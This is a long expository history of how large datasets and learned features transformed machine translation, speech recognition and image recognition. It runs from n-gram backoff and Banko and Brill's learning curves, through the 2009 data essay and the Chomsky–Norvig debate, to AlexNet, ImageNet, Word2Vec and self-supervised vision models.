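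The results were mixed at first. In DARPA's 1993 tests, which scored translations from 0 to 1, IBM's system was more fluent than Systran, a commercial program built on decades of hand-written rules (0.58 to 0.54), but preserved less of the meaning (0.67 to 0.74). Statistical translation overtook rule-based systems about ten years later, after researchers had switched from translating single words to translating short phrases and much more text had become available.

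### Two trillion words and a stupid formula

*First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2005 talk by Franz Och of Google that made academics in the audience worry about their grant applications. Och's chart showed translation quality improving steadily as the language model's corpus grew past a trillion words. Each doubling of the text brought the same improvement.

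The full account came in Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007), a paper with the same title as the later patent application. Its models counted sequences of up to five words in as many as two trillion words of text. Kneser-Ney smoothing was too expensive at that size, so the team used a formula they called "stupid backoff":

$$S(w_5 \mid w_1 w_2 w_3 w_4) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{f(w_1 w_2 w_3 w_4 w_5)}{f(w_1 w_2 w_3 w_4)} & \text{if the five-word sequence occurs} \\[2ex] 0.4 \times S(w_5 \mid w_2 w_3 w_4) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

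If the sequence is missing, the program drops the earliest word, multiplies the score by 0.4 and tries again, down to single words if necessary. In the sailing corpus, "sale" after "the" scores 0.4 × 1/18, or 0.022, and "the sail dropped" scores 15 times as high as "the sale dropped". The scores of all the words that might follow "the" add up to 1.27, so they are not probabilities, but a translation program only has to rank its candidates. The patent application also gives ways to calculate a separate penalty for each length, such as 0.70 for going from five words to four, but one fixed number was enough.

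The team chose the name "stupid backoff" when they thought such a simple scheme could not work. On small corpora, it clearly performed worse than Kneser-Ney. At 31 billion words, the largest corpus on which they trained both, it performed nearly as well, and training took 8 hours on 400 machines, compared with two days for Kneser-Ney. In *Language Modeling in the Era of Abundant Data*, Chelba (2017) similarly found that Kneser-Ney's lead over Katz's method shrank between 10 and 100 billion words.

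Brants and colleagues measured translation quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences a translation shares with human translations. Each doubling of news text added roughly half a point, while doubling general web text added only about 0.15. At that rate, a thousand times as much web text would add about 1.5 points.

More translated text helped more than this. Khayrallah and Koehn (2018), in *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, plot scores for a phrase-based system at eleven corpus sizes, each double the last. The score rose from 16.4 to 28.6, about 1.2 points per doubling. Adding a big language model built from extra English text added 5.4 points at the smallest size and 1.8 at the largest, so the extra text helped most where translations were scarce.

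Stupid backoff's advantage was that it required less computation, but this did not last. Saphra and colleagues recount how a university group with modest hardware won the 2013 comparison for translation into English, thanks to a more efficient program for building language models. A year later researchers trained a Kneser-Ney model on 975 billion words.

### What people still supplied

A speech recognizer of this period needed a pronunciation dictionary, which specialists had usually written by hand, and a list of sound units, about 40 for English. People also transcribed the training recordings. Developers set by hand how much weight to give the language model relative to the acoustic model, because simply multiplying the two models' probabilities gave poor results.

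Statistical translation systems did not need a hand-written French grammar, but they did need millions of sentences from people who knew French. Developers used translations that institutions had already paid for, such as the proceedings of Canada's parliament and the United Nations. For many other languages, they had to find other sources. Saphra and colleagues list corpora made from Bible translations and from the proceedings of Nunavut's legislature, and a Haitian Creole corpus that researchers put together quickly after the 2010 earthquake. They add that most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages still have no machine translation.

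### Church's objection

Kenneth Church, who helped start the statistical revival, recalled that in the early 1990s "all we wanted was a seat at the table". By 2011 statistical methods dominated the field, and Church (2011) argued in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* that researchers had pursued the easy gains and stopped teaching students about the problems that counting can't solve. He thought those problems would return once the easy gains ran out. He expected translation to use increasingly rich linguistic representations, and speech recognition to need information about stress.

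Noam Chomsky had described one such problem in the 1950s. In "The sails that the crew raised at dawn were torn", the verb "were" agrees with "sails", but six words separate them. A five-word model must choose between "was" and "were" using only "crew raised at dawn". A larger corpus will not help, because "sails" is outside the model's window.

Church was right about the problem but mostly wrong about the remedy. Researchers spent years adding grammar to statistical translation, but Saphra and colleagues conclude that this work left no lasting inventions based on syntax or meaning. Google's statistical system was still a lookup table of phrases when Google retired it. Neural networks replaced it, and they can use distant words without a hand-written grammar. In Khayrallah and Koehn's comparison, a neural system scored 1.6 on the smallest corpus but 31.1 on the largest, where it beat the phrase-based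 system even when that system used a big language model. Speech recognition also moved to neural networks, which get whatever information about stress they use from the sound itself. *The Future of Computational Linguistics* (Church and Liberman, 2021) describes a field whose fashions change repeatedly, but the move to neural networks did not bring back hand-written grammar.

His argument is stronger where text is scarce. Splitting Arabic words into stems and endings improved statistical translation when the corpus was small but helped little when it was large, so knowledge of grammar could make up for some of the missing data. Linguists have also found new work on large systems. *Scaling Model and Data for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) describes Seed-X, a 2025 translation model whose training data includes linguists' step-by-step reasoning about translations.

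## Learning curves to a billion words, and the 2009 essay

Six years before Google's team published its results on two trillion words, Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft wanted to improve a grammar checker. Designing new features or a new learning method would have taken a lot of work, so they decided to first test how existing methods performed with much more text.

At the time, most researchers trained on a million words or less, although the web already held hundreds of billions. When Banko and Brill trained a program on larger and larger parts of the Brown corpus, its accuracy seemed to level off toward the end, so a million words looked like enough.

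### A thousand times more text

For the main experiment they collected a billion words of training text from news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts and literature. They tested the programs on a separate million words from the *Wall Street Journal*. The programs had to choose between the two words in each of ten pairs: accept/except, affect/effect, among/between, its/it's, peace/piece, principal/principle, then/than, their/there, weather/whether and your/you're.

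Banko and Brill compared five learning programs, or learners. By their description, the simplest, a memory-based learner, used only the words on either side of the gap, although they also say that all five had the same features. To fill the gap in "ask ___ she swims", it looks for training sentences with "ask" before the gap and "she" after it, then picks the word that was more common there. If it finds none, it tries "ask" alone, then "she" alone, and finally picks the more common word overall. The other four, including Golding and Roth's method, winnow, could also use words farther away and parts of speech.

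Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the corpus size. With N for the number of words,

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b \log_{10} N$$

so every tenfold increase in text adds about the same number of percentage points, b. The worst learner with 20 million words beat the best one with a million. One learner could not handle more than 100 million words, but the others were still improving at a billion.

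The memory-based learner was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion, so a test on a small corpus could not show which method to choose for a large one. More text made up for a poor method, but the method still mattered when every learner had the same text.

Most other tasks need labels added by hand, so Banko and Brill also ran a test that treated only the first million words as labeled. They trained ten versions of one learner on random samples of those words and ran them on the rest of the corpus. Where all ten versions agreed, Banko and Brill added the answer to the training data as if it were correct. Their companion paper, *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001), gives the accuracy for two word pairs.

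| Training text | then/than | among/between |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million words with correct labels | 96.2% | 81.8% |
| The same, plus 10 million words that the program labeled | 96.2% | 83.4% |
| The same, plus 100 million | 97.2% | 82.7% |
| The same, plus 500 million | 95.9% | 82.5% |
| 1 billion words with correct labels | 98.8% | 90.2% |

Training on a thousand times as much correctly labeled text removed two thirds of the errors for "then" and "than" and almost half for "among" and "between". When the program trained on its own labels, accuracy rose a little and then fell, because it was training on its own mistakes. When Banko and Brill kept all its labels instead of only the unanimous ones, accuracy for "among" and "between" dropped to 53% at 500 million words, about as good as guessing.

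Combining methods also stopped helping as the corpus grew. Letting three learners vote improved accuracy on small corpora but lowered it on the largest ones, where the learners made more of the same mistakes.

### Errors that more text could not fix

Banko and Brill then examined a sample of the errors that winnow still made after training on a billion words. They attributed 57% to sparse context, meaning that the sentence contained a helpful word that had never appeared in the training text. Their example is "It's baseball's only team-owned spring training site". More text could fix such errors, as could grouping similar words so that what the program learns about one applies to the others.

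Another 42% came from ambiguous context, as in "It's like you're king of the hill". The nearby words fit both "your" and "you're", and a reader has to read the whole sentence to decide. More text does not help, because the program's features leave out the rest of the sentence. The remaining 1% were mistakes in the newspaper. None of the sampled errors resembled Banko and Brill's swimming sentence, in which "sunny" points to the wrong answer.

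The straight line therefore has to bend eventually. For "among" and "between", the accuracy in the table rises by 2.8 points with each tenfold increase in training words, and at that rate it would reach 100% at about three trillion words. Ambiguous sentences would stop the rise earlier unless somebody changed the features.

Banko and Brill concluded that researchers should spend less time comparing methods on small corpora and more on building large ones. They also estimated the cost of building one for a task without free labels, marking the part of speech of every word. Paying people $10 an hour to check a billion labels from an automatic tagger would cost $15 million. If software could find all the tagger's mistakes and group them so that one correction fixed ten, the cost would fall to $200,000. No such software existed. The approach in the 2009 essay was instead to look for data that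 needed no labeling.

### The 2009 essay

Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira published *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* in the March/April 2009 issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems*. The title adapts that of a 1960 article by the physicist Eugene Wigner about how well short formulas describe nature. Language has no such formulas, and even an incomplete grammar of English runs to more than 1,700 pages.

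Speech recognition and translation had been the great successes of statistical methods, even though they are much harder than sorting documents by topic. The three Google researchers argue that this is because people already caption broadcasts and translate documents every day, which produces huge numbers of examples. Hardly anyone marks parts of speech except for research, so a developer has to pay experts, who are slow and often disagree.

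They also recommend memorizing before generalizing. Translation programs of the time stored enormous tables of phrases and used general rules only where these did better, as with dates and numbers. They write that "simple models and a lot of data trump more elaborate models" trained on less. But in this comparison the simple models also have more data. When Banko and Brill gave every learner a billion words, the one that memorized came last. In 2009 the advice made sense largely because only simple models were practical to train on so much text.

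Halevy, Norvig and Pereira warn against throwing away rare events, because much of the web consists of events that are individually rare but collectively common. But the trillion-word Google collection they praise leaves out words that occurred fewer than 200 times and longer sequences that occurred fewer than 40 times.

Finally, they suspect that many tasks have a threshold of data above which a program could manage without general rules. People care about only a limited number of distinctions, and a billion or so examples may cover nearly all of them. The main evidence for this came from photographs.

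### Filling holes in photographs

In *Scene Completion Using Millions of Photographs*, Hays and Efros (2007) set out to remove an unwanted object from a picture and fill the hole convincingly. Earlier programs copied texture from elsewhere in the same picture, which doesn't work if the missing part is the only roof in it. Hays and Efros instead copied from other people's pictures, downloading 2.3 million from the photo-sharing site Flickr, mainly of landscapes, cities and travel.

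Their program divides each picture into a 4-by-4 grid and records the colors and the directions of the edges in each cell. It uses these records to find the pictures most like the damaged one, then searches those for a patch that matches the area around the hole. It blends in the best patches and offers the user 20 versions to choose from. Nobody labels the pictures or trains the program.

Hays and Efros found the results very discouraging with 10,000 pictures, but saw a "qualitative leap" with a million. They showed 20 people a mixture of real photographs, their own results and those of an earlier program. With no time limit, the viewers took 37% of Hays and Efros's results for real photographs, compared with 10% of the earlier program's. They judged only 87% of the real photographs to be real.

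This is good evidence that more pictures helped, but weak evidence for a threshold. Hays and Efros describe two collections, one a hundred times the size of the other, and give no scores for the smaller. A steady rise like the one Banko and Brill measured could look just as dramatic when only two sizes are compared.

A reader of The Noisy Channel, Daniel Tunkelang's blog, objected that the method could work only at places like the Eiffel Tower, which millions of people have photographed. Norvig replied in the comments that the program can use pictures of other streets, not just the same one. He was right about ordinary streets, but the objection has some force for unusual scenes, since Hays and Efros report that the program often fails to find a good match for them.

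### The quarrel over the Semantic Web

Under the Semantic Web plan, a hotel would publish its dates, prices and location in a standard format, and any booking program could then use them. Norvig had challenged the plan in public before. Grand Text Auto (2006) reports that at an AI conference in July 2006, he told Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, that many people couldn't write even an ordinary web page correctly, that market leaders had no reason to share their data, and that some users would cheat. Berners-Lee replied that people weren't supposed to write every description by hand.

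The essay of 2009 lists four obstacles:

- **Writing the ontologies.** Common concepts such as dates and places already have formal definitions, but there are too many rare ones to define by hand. At Project Halo's price of $10,000 a page, a trillion web pages would cost $10 quadrillion.
- **Difficulty.** Anyone with a keyboard can publish a page of text, while a service that follows the standards takes specialized skills that small sites lack.
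- **Competition.** Rival groups promote rival ontologies, and a company that dominates its market may want none, since a shared one would help its competitors.
- **Errors and deception.** There was no established way to deal with mistaken premises or with people who lie.

Even if publishers overcame all four, programs would still have to interpret what people wrote. In a column formally labeled "Company Name", the entry "HP" might mean Hewlett-Packard or the drilling company Helmerich & Payne. Halevy, Norvig and Pereira propose learning such meanings from the web itself. Researchers had already extracted 2.5 million different sets of column headings from 150 million tables. If two headings rarely occur in the same table but always occur with the same other headings, they probably mean the same thing.

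Critics accused Google of hypocrisy. In a post that Tunkelang quotes, a blogger named Stefano argued that the company would not have succeeded without the link tag, which is machine-readable structure that people add to their pages by hand. Google ranks a page partly by the links that lead to it. Norvig answered that he had nothing against structure, but thought it better to use the noisy data that hundreds of millions of people produce anyway than to ask a few researchers for perfect data.

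Links support both sides. People add them for their readers, so Google gets them for free, but it can use them only because every page follows the same standard. Google has also asked for more structure when needed. Paterson, in *We were promised Strong AI, but instead we got metadata analysis*, notes that in 2005 Google introduced Sitemaps, machine-readable lists of pages that site owners supply.

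In 2011 Google, Microsoft and Yahoo launched schema.org, a shared vocabulary for describing things like products, recipes and events. Many sites use it because search engines then display their pages more attractively. Publishers will describe some things if they benefit, though the essay was right that they would not describe everything.

### How the advice has aged

The essay ends by telling readers to use unlabeled data, to keep all the detail in the data instead of summarizing it, and to work with the words a language already has. The advice on unlabeled data has held up well. Large language models get most of their ability from pretraining on ordinary text. Because people wrote that text, the models aren't learning from their own guesses, which was the problem Banko and Brill ran into.

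The position paper *Changing the World by Changing the Data* (2021) argues that nobody can avoid choosing which text to use, because taking whatever is available is also a choice. Halevy, Norvig and Pereira accepted the spelling errors and broken sentences of the unfiltered web in exchange for its size. Developers of language models now work hard to filter them out.

The advice to keep all the detail has held up less well. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 37 tokens per parameter, so its parameters can hold only a summary of most of its training text. Chatbots that retrieve documents keep a store of them, as the scene-completion program kept its pictures, but they still need a trained network to use what they retrieve.

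The 2009 essay's recommendation to rely on words and their counts has failed. Halevy, Norvig and Pereira thought abstract groupings of words were hard to learn, hard to check and likely to lose information. Neural networks have since learned such representations from the same kind of text, and they beat counts at translation, speech recognition and nearly every other language task. Banko and Brill had come closer to this approach in 2001, when they suggested grouping similar words to deal with sparse context. The essay was right that abstract representations are hard to check, and researchers are still working on ways to do it.

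### When a bigger sample does not help

In *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates* (2002), James Curran and Miles Osborne of the University of Edinburgh tested Banko and Brill's conclusion on a simple statistic, word frequency. They joined 1.145 billion words of news text and recalculated the frequencies every five million words. Most of the very common words, such as "the", were within about 10% of their final frequency after the first five million words. Many ordinary words, such as "speculation", took around 800 million words to get that close.

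The estimated probability of "tightness" never stabilized, although the word occurs 2,652 times. If its occurrences were independent, the error from chance would be only about 2% (1/√2,652 ≈ 0.019). But words come in bursts, when a story is in the news or an editor likes a phrase. "Cricket" had two periods of frequent use and then almost disappeared. Curran and Osborne concluded that large corpora require more work on models, because a word's probability has to depend on more of its context.

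Bursts in word frequency affect Banko and Brill's task less. If a storm doubles the frequency of "weather" for a week, the correct word in "ask ___ she swims" is still "whether". Banko and Brill also mixed sentences from all their sources, which spreads the bursts out. Still, Curran and Osborne were right about what language models would need. Current models take thousands of earlier tokens into account, so a word can become much more probable once its topic has come up.

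Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, points out in *Big Data needs Big Model* (2014) that large datasets are seldom random samples, so they need a model that connects the people in the sample with the population. His example is a series of polls on the Xbox game console before the 2012 US presidential election, whose respondents differed greatly from the electorate.

Suppose that 80% of a poll's respondents are men, although men are only half of all voters, and that a candidate has the support of 40% of men and 60% of women. The raw poll puts the candidate at 44%. Polling ten times as many people with the same mix of men and women would still give 44%, with a smaller margin of error. Weighting the two groups by their share of the electorate gives the correct figure, 50%. Gelman and his colleagues did this with many small groups, using a statistical model to estimate support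 in groups with few respondents, and their forecasts came close to those of the leading poll analysts.

A commenter objected that a store chain with a record of every purchase doesn't need a sample. Gelman replied that the chain usually wants to know what customers will do next year, and last year's records are only a sample of that. Another commenter said that such models require expertise, which uses up some of the money saved on polling. Gelman agreed but expected better software to make the modeling easier. Web text is also an unrepresentative sample, because it contains far more from some groups than from others, and collecting more of it doesn't change the proportions.

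### Chomsky and Norvig

Some critics thought the essay had missed the point of studying language. In a review, Matthew Hurst accepted data without theory but argued that reasoning requires a world of semantic objects. Pereira replied in *Strings are not Meanings* (2009), on his blog Earning My Turns, that "data with no theory" was a straw man. He also denied that semantic objects exist, and held that meaning consists of relations, such as those between the words on a screen, the state of a reader's brain and the situation the words describe.

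The linguist Noam Chomsky made the best-known version of this criticism at a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in May 2011, when the psychologist Steven Pinker asked him about statistical models. According to the transcript on Language Log, Chomsky said researchers had begun to count "approximating unanalyzed data" as success, which he thought was new in the history of science. He compared this to studying bees by filming swarms and calculating what they will probably do next. He said this might predict their behavior well, but biologists run experiments because they want to know how bees communicate.

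In his reply, *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, Norvig agrees that predicting well does not prove a theory, but counts it as evidence that something in the model is right. He also thinks Chomsky underrates accurate description. His example is the spelling rule "I before E except after C", which sounds like an insight. Counts from a trillion words of English showed that "I before E" alone is right 79% of the time, and that adding "except after C" lowers this to 75%, because of words like "science" and "ancient".

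They also disagreed about what statistics can do. In 1957 Chomsky pointed out that neither "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" nor the same words in reverse order had ever occurred in a speaker's experience, though only the first is grammatical. He took this as a reason to doubt that statistical models could explain grammar. Norvig cites a model that Pereira published in 2001, which makes the first sentence 200,000 times as probable as the second. Norvig's own cruder model, trained only on books from before 1955, makes it 10,000 times as probable. Pereira's model sorted words into abstract categories during training, an approach that the 2009 essay, which he co-wrote, advised against.

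Norvig won the argument about what statistical models can do. Language models now write grammatical English without being given a grammar. But he concedes that statistical models describe what happens without explaining why, which was Chomsky's main complaint. We also learn little from them about how children learn to speak. By a common estimate, a child hears or reads about 100 million words before age 13, while Llama 3.1 405B trained on about 150,000 times as many tokens.

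## From designed features to learned ones

Banko and Brill's programs could not use the parts of a sentence that their features left out, however much text they had. People had to design better features to capture those parts. In image recognition, designing features was most of the work, because a program receives a photograph as a grid of brightness values, and nearly all of them change when the camera moves or a cloud covers the sun. Around 2012, features learned by neural networks began to replace those designed by people.

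### Visual words

Around 2010, a program that had to name the main object in a photograph, such as a sailing boat, needed measurements that stayed the same when the light changed. The usual choice was SIFT, the scale-invariant feature transform, which Lowe designed for recognizing the same object or scene in different photographs (*Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints*, 2004).

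SIFT uses the differences in brightness between neighboring pixels. At the edge of a white sail the brightness jumps, so the difference is large, and its direction is from dark to light. The program divides a window of 16 by 16 pixels into 16 cells and adds up the differences in each of eight directions within each cell. This gives 16 × 8 = 128 numbers, according to the University of Washington's *SIFT descriptor*. The program then scales them as a vector to a fixed length, so doubling the contrast, which doubles all 128 numbers, doesn't change the result. Making every pixel 30 units brighter doesn't change it either, because the differences stay the same.

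A close relative, HOG (histograms of oriented gradients), divides a larger window into a grid of cells and keeps track of where each cell is. Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs introduced it in 2005. Their version described a window of 64 by 128 pixels with 3,780 numbers, and it worked well for finding people standing in a street.

The next step borrows from programs that sort documents by counting words. In *Visual Categorization with Bags of Keypoints*, Csurka, Dance and colleagues grouped the measurements from many pictures and treated each group as a "visual word". A common way to form 1,000 groups is to start with 1,000 random centers, assign each measurement to the nearest center, move each center to the average of its measurements, and repeat the last two steps. One visual word might stand for a sloping edge and another for ripples.

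Lecture slides from ENS (2011), a Paris university, suggest taking a patch every six pixels. A photograph of 500 by 375 pixels then yields 4,860 patches at the smallest size. The program replaces each patch with its nearest visual word and counts how often each word occurs. With h₁ to h₁₀₀₀ for the counts, the score for "sailboat" is

$$s = b + \sum_{j=1}^{1000} w_j h_j$$

Training on labeled photographs sets the weights w and the constant b. The program then picks the category with the highest score. The counts don't show whether the ripples are above or below the sail, so many developers added separate counts for different parts of the picture.

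In *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, Li (2010) describes testing several such classifiers on 10,000 categories. The basic version took about a year of processor time to train. Accuracy reached only 6.4%, though random guessing would have scored 0.01%.

### How training finds a filter

A convolutional network replaces SIFT with filters, which are small grids of weights. At each position in the image, the network multiplies the weights by the pixels beneath them and adds up the results. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, explain that every unit in a set applies the same filter to its own small area. The designer decides that these units share a filter, and training sets the filter's weights.

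Take a filter with just two weights, covering two neighboring pixels, where 0 is black and 1 is white. It should output 1 at the edge of the sail, where the pixels are 0 and 1, and 0 inside the sail, where both are 1. For pixels p₁ and p₂ and a target t, the output and the loss are

$$s = w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2, \qquad L = \tfrac{1}{2}(s - t)^2$$

The loss changes with weight wᵢ at a rate of (s − t)pᵢ, and training subtracts a fraction of this rate from the weight. Suppose both weights start at 0.1 and the fraction is one half. At the edge, the output is 0.1 when it should be 1. The left pixel is 0, so w₁ stays the same, while w₂ rises by 0.45 to 0.55. Inside the sail, the output is 0.65 when it should be 0, so both weights fall by 0.325, to −0.225 and 0.225. After ten rounds they are −0.94 and 0.94, approaching −1 and 1. A filter with those weights subtracts the left pixel from the right one,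 which is the kind of difference Lowe built into SIFT by hand.

In a deep network, other layers come between the filter and the loss. If the next layer multiplies the filter's output by v, the rate becomes

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = (s - t)\,v\,p_i$$

Backpropagation repeats this multiplication for each layer, from the last to the first, so a single wrong answer can lead to changes in the filters of every layer.

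Krizhevsky and his coauthors' network, now known as AlexNet, starts from the raw colors of the boat photograph. After training, most filters in its first layer respond to edges at a particular angle or to patches of color. Later layers combine these responses into larger patterns, and the last layer gives a probability for each of 1,000 categories. Training adjusts all 60 million parameters to lower the same loss, whereas the clustering that produced visual words formed groups without regard to whether they would help distinguish a boat from a bridge.

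| Step | Classifier of about 2010 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Measure small patches | Designed: SIFT | Learned filters |
| Group the measurements into patterns | Learned by clustering, without labels | Learned filters in later layers |
| Summarize the whole picture | Designed: a histogram | Learned weights in a designed layout |
| Choose a category | Learned from labels | Learned from labels |
| Decide which categories exist | Designed | Designed |

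### ImageNet and its labels

AlexNet needed far more labeled pictures than earlier datasets had. It got them from ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li and colleagues built on WordNet, a hand-made database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy. Li called ImageNet a "knowledge ontology" as well as a dataset. ImageNet, the best-known dataset of the deep-learning era, therefore took its categories from the kind of resource that the 2009 essay described as too expensive to build for everything.

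The team searched the web for each noun, adding synonyms and translations to find more pictures. On average, only 26% of the results for mammals showed the right animal, and for the vaquita, a rare porpoise, only 3% did, so people had to check the pictures. Li estimated that checking 10,000 pictures in each of 40,000 categories would take 19 years of work, with three people checking each picture at a rate of two pictures a second. In the summer of 2008 the team turned to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and it hired more than 25,000 workers there.

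Workers saw a definition and a set of pictures, and clicked on the pictures that matched. The definitions mattered because one category called "keyboard", for example, was a rack with hooks for keys. Some workers didn't read them, so the team added quizzes. According to Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, at least ten people judged a first sample of pictures in each category, and a program used their answers to work out how much agreement the remaining pictures needed. A picture might need five votes to be labelled a Burmese cat, but far fewer to be labelled a cat of any breed. A check of 1,500 test pictures found five wrong labels.

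ImageNet had 3.2 million pictures when Deng et al. (2009) presented it in *ImageNet*, and more than 14 million in 21,841 categories by August 2014. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that researchers who say "ImageNet" usually mean a much smaller subset, the data for the 2012 competition. This subset has 1,000 categories and about 1.28 million training pictures. The organizers had just replaced 90 categories with dog breeds, bringing the number of breeds to 120.

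### The 2012 competition

Each program could give five categories per picture, and its answer counted as correct if one of them matched the label. The share of pictures it got wrong is its top-5 error. AlexNet's was 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the best entry with designed features, from the University of Tokyo. The 15.3% often quoted for AlexNet comes from a version that also trained on other ImageNet pictures, so 16.4% is the fairer comparison.

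The winning entries of 2010 and 2011 used designed features and had error rates of 28.2% and 25.8%. The Tokyo result was no better than the previous year's winning result, though the new dog breeds may have made the task harder. In 2013 nearly all teams used convolutional networks, and the winning error rate fell to 11.7%. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives winning error rates of 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained person.

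Learned features explain only part of the jump, because convolutional networks had been using them to recognize handwritten digits since the late 1980s. AlexNet also had over a million labeled pictures, graphics processors fast enough to train on them, and dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network relies less on any one of them. Its designers added mirror images and shifted copies of the training pictures, because a network with 60 million parameters could otherwise have memorized much of the data.

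### Words as lists of numbers

In language, the equivalent of a learned filter is a word embedding, a list of numbers like the 64 that Brenneis's network used for each word. Word2Vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google published in 2013, could learn such lists from billions of words of text with little computation.

One version gives each word a list v for when it is the word in question and a list u for when it appears nearby. Training raises the probability that real neighbors belong together and lowers it for random pairs. The probability is

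$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u \cdot v}}$$

where u · v means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results.

Suppose that "boat" already has the list (2, 0.1) because it often occurs near "harbor", whose list as a neighbor is (1, 0). "Yacht" is rare and still has its random starting list, (0.1, 0.2). Then the program reads "the yacht left the harbor". For this pair, u · v is 0.1, so p is 0.525. Training adds (1 − p) × u to the list for "yacht", which becomes (0.575, 0.2) if the program takes a full step. The cosine of the angle between two lists is a common measure of their similarity and equals 1 when they point the same way. For "yacht" and "boat", it rises from 0.49 to 0.96 after this one sentence, although the two words never appeared together. Real training takes much smaller steps and uses hundreds of numbers per word.

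A network can then apply what it has learned about "the boat sank" to "the yacht sank". Such abstract representations, which the 2009 essay advised against, do lose some distinctions. For example, "hot" and "cold" get similar lists because people use them in similar sentences.

### One network for speech, another for translation

Neural networks first replaced only one part of the speech recognizer. In 2011 Microsoft researchers used a deep network to estimate the sound probabilities in a hidden Markov model, and kept the pronunciation dictionary and the language model. Errors on recorded telephone conversations fell from 27.4% of words to 18.5%. The old and new systems had trained on the same 309 hours of speech.

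Next, researchers trained single networks to turn sound directly into text. In 2017 Chung-Cheng Chiu and colleagues at Google compared such a network with their best conventional recognizer on voice searches. The network got 5.6% of words wrong and the conventional system 6.7%. The network needed no pronunciation dictionary because it wrote pieces of words, but it still used a separate language model to re-rank its best guesses.

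Translation changed in the same way. A neural translator turns the French sentence into lists of numbers and produces the English one word at a time. Training adjusts the whole network together, so nobody has to build a phrase table or a model of word order. When Google switched in 2016, its researchers reported that the neural system made 60% fewer errors on average than the phrase-based one when people rated translations of simple, isolated sentences. But neural systems need more translated text than phrase-based ones. One that Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles tested in 2017 was almost useless when they trained it on their smallest corpus.

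### Three hundred million pictures

By 2017 networks had grown much larger, but researchers still trained most of them on the same million or so ImageNet pictures. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2017) tested the effect of more data. It used JFT-300M, Google's internal collection of 300 million pictures in 18,291 categories. An algorithm had labeled the pictures using web pages and users' behavior, and about 20% of the labels were wrong; some pictures of tortoise-shell glasses, for instance, were labeled "tortoise".

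The team trained a network to predict these labels, then trained it further on other tasks. One was object detection, in which a program draws a box around each object and names it. A network first trained on ImageNet scored 34.3 out of 100, one first trained on JFT-300M scored 36.7, and one first trained on both scored 37.4. In segmentation, which means assigning every pixel to an object or the background, the same three networks scored 73.6, 75.3 and 76.5.

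Sun and colleagues also trained on random samples of 10, 30 and 100 million pictures. Detection and segmentation improved roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of pictures, as accuracy had for Banko and Brill. But each sample went through the network four times, so larger samples also meant more training, and the curve mixes the two effects. Clean labels also mattered. With 30 million noisily labelled pictures, detection scored 31.9 on a validation set, below the 34.5 it scored after 150 passes through ImageNet's 1.2 million.

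The larger dataset helped small networks less than large ones. Replacing ImageNet with JFT-300M raised the score of a 50-layer network by 1.87 points and that of a 152-layer network by 3. This may explain why an earlier team, using smaller networks, had seen little further gain at 100 million pictures. The number of categories hardly mattered. Networks trained on 30 million pictures scored 31.2 points with labels from about 1,000 categories and 31.9 with labels from all 18,291.

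People still supplied some knowledge directly. Where the algorithm had found only "apple", a hand-designed hierarchy added "fruit".

### Pictures without labels

Even an algorithm needs web pages with useful words on them, and many medical scans and satellite images have no such text. In self-supervised learning, the program makes its own training task out of the data. *Self-supervised pretraining for an iterative image size agnostic vision transformer* (2026) traces the approach to work on language, including Word2Vec, where the surrounding words supply the answers. Pictures are harder because a program can assign a probability to every possible missing word but not to every possible missing patch of an image.

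One solution is to compare two views of the same picture. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 6.7-billion-parameter network from Meta that trains this way. The program cuts two large and eight small pieces out of each photograph. One copy of the network, the student, has to give a small piece the same description that another copy, the teacher, gives a large piece. A piece of sail therefore gets a description similar to the whole boat's. The student also has to describe patches that the program hides from it. The teacher's parameters are a running average of the student's.

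To test the features, the team froze the network and trained only a linear classifier on ImageNet's labels. After a shortened training run, its first guess was right for 87.2% of pictures. Sun and colleagues' network, which had used labels throughout, reached 79.2% in a similar test. But DINOv3 has about 150 times as many parameters, so the comparison doesn't show how much the labels matter. A detector built on the finished network, which was still frozen, scored 66.1 on the detection benchmark Sun and colleagues had used, ahead of specialized systems whose developers had trained every layer for the task.

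*Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) made a fairer comparison by training two kinds of network on the same two billion web pictures. CLIP learned to match pictures with their captions, while the other kind saw only the pictures. The team then connected each network to a language model and tested it on 16 sets of questions about images. CLIP mostly stopped improving at 3 billion parameters. The picture-only networks kept improving, and from 5 billion parameters their average score was higher than CLIP's. Training on more examples stopped raising scores on most kinds of question after two to four billion, but scores on reading text and charts were still rising at eight billion. When the team trained on ImageNet alone, larger networks did no better than small ones.

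So captions aren't necessary for learning good visual features. But they still helped determine which pictures were in the training data, because Fan and colleagues used a collection of images whose captions matched terms on a long list.

### What the designer still decides

Lao (2026) argues in *Position* that training without labels still involves human supervision. People decide what to photograph and usually put it in the middle of the frame. Many of the results of a search for "cup" show the handle on the right. A network trained on such pictures inherits these biases.

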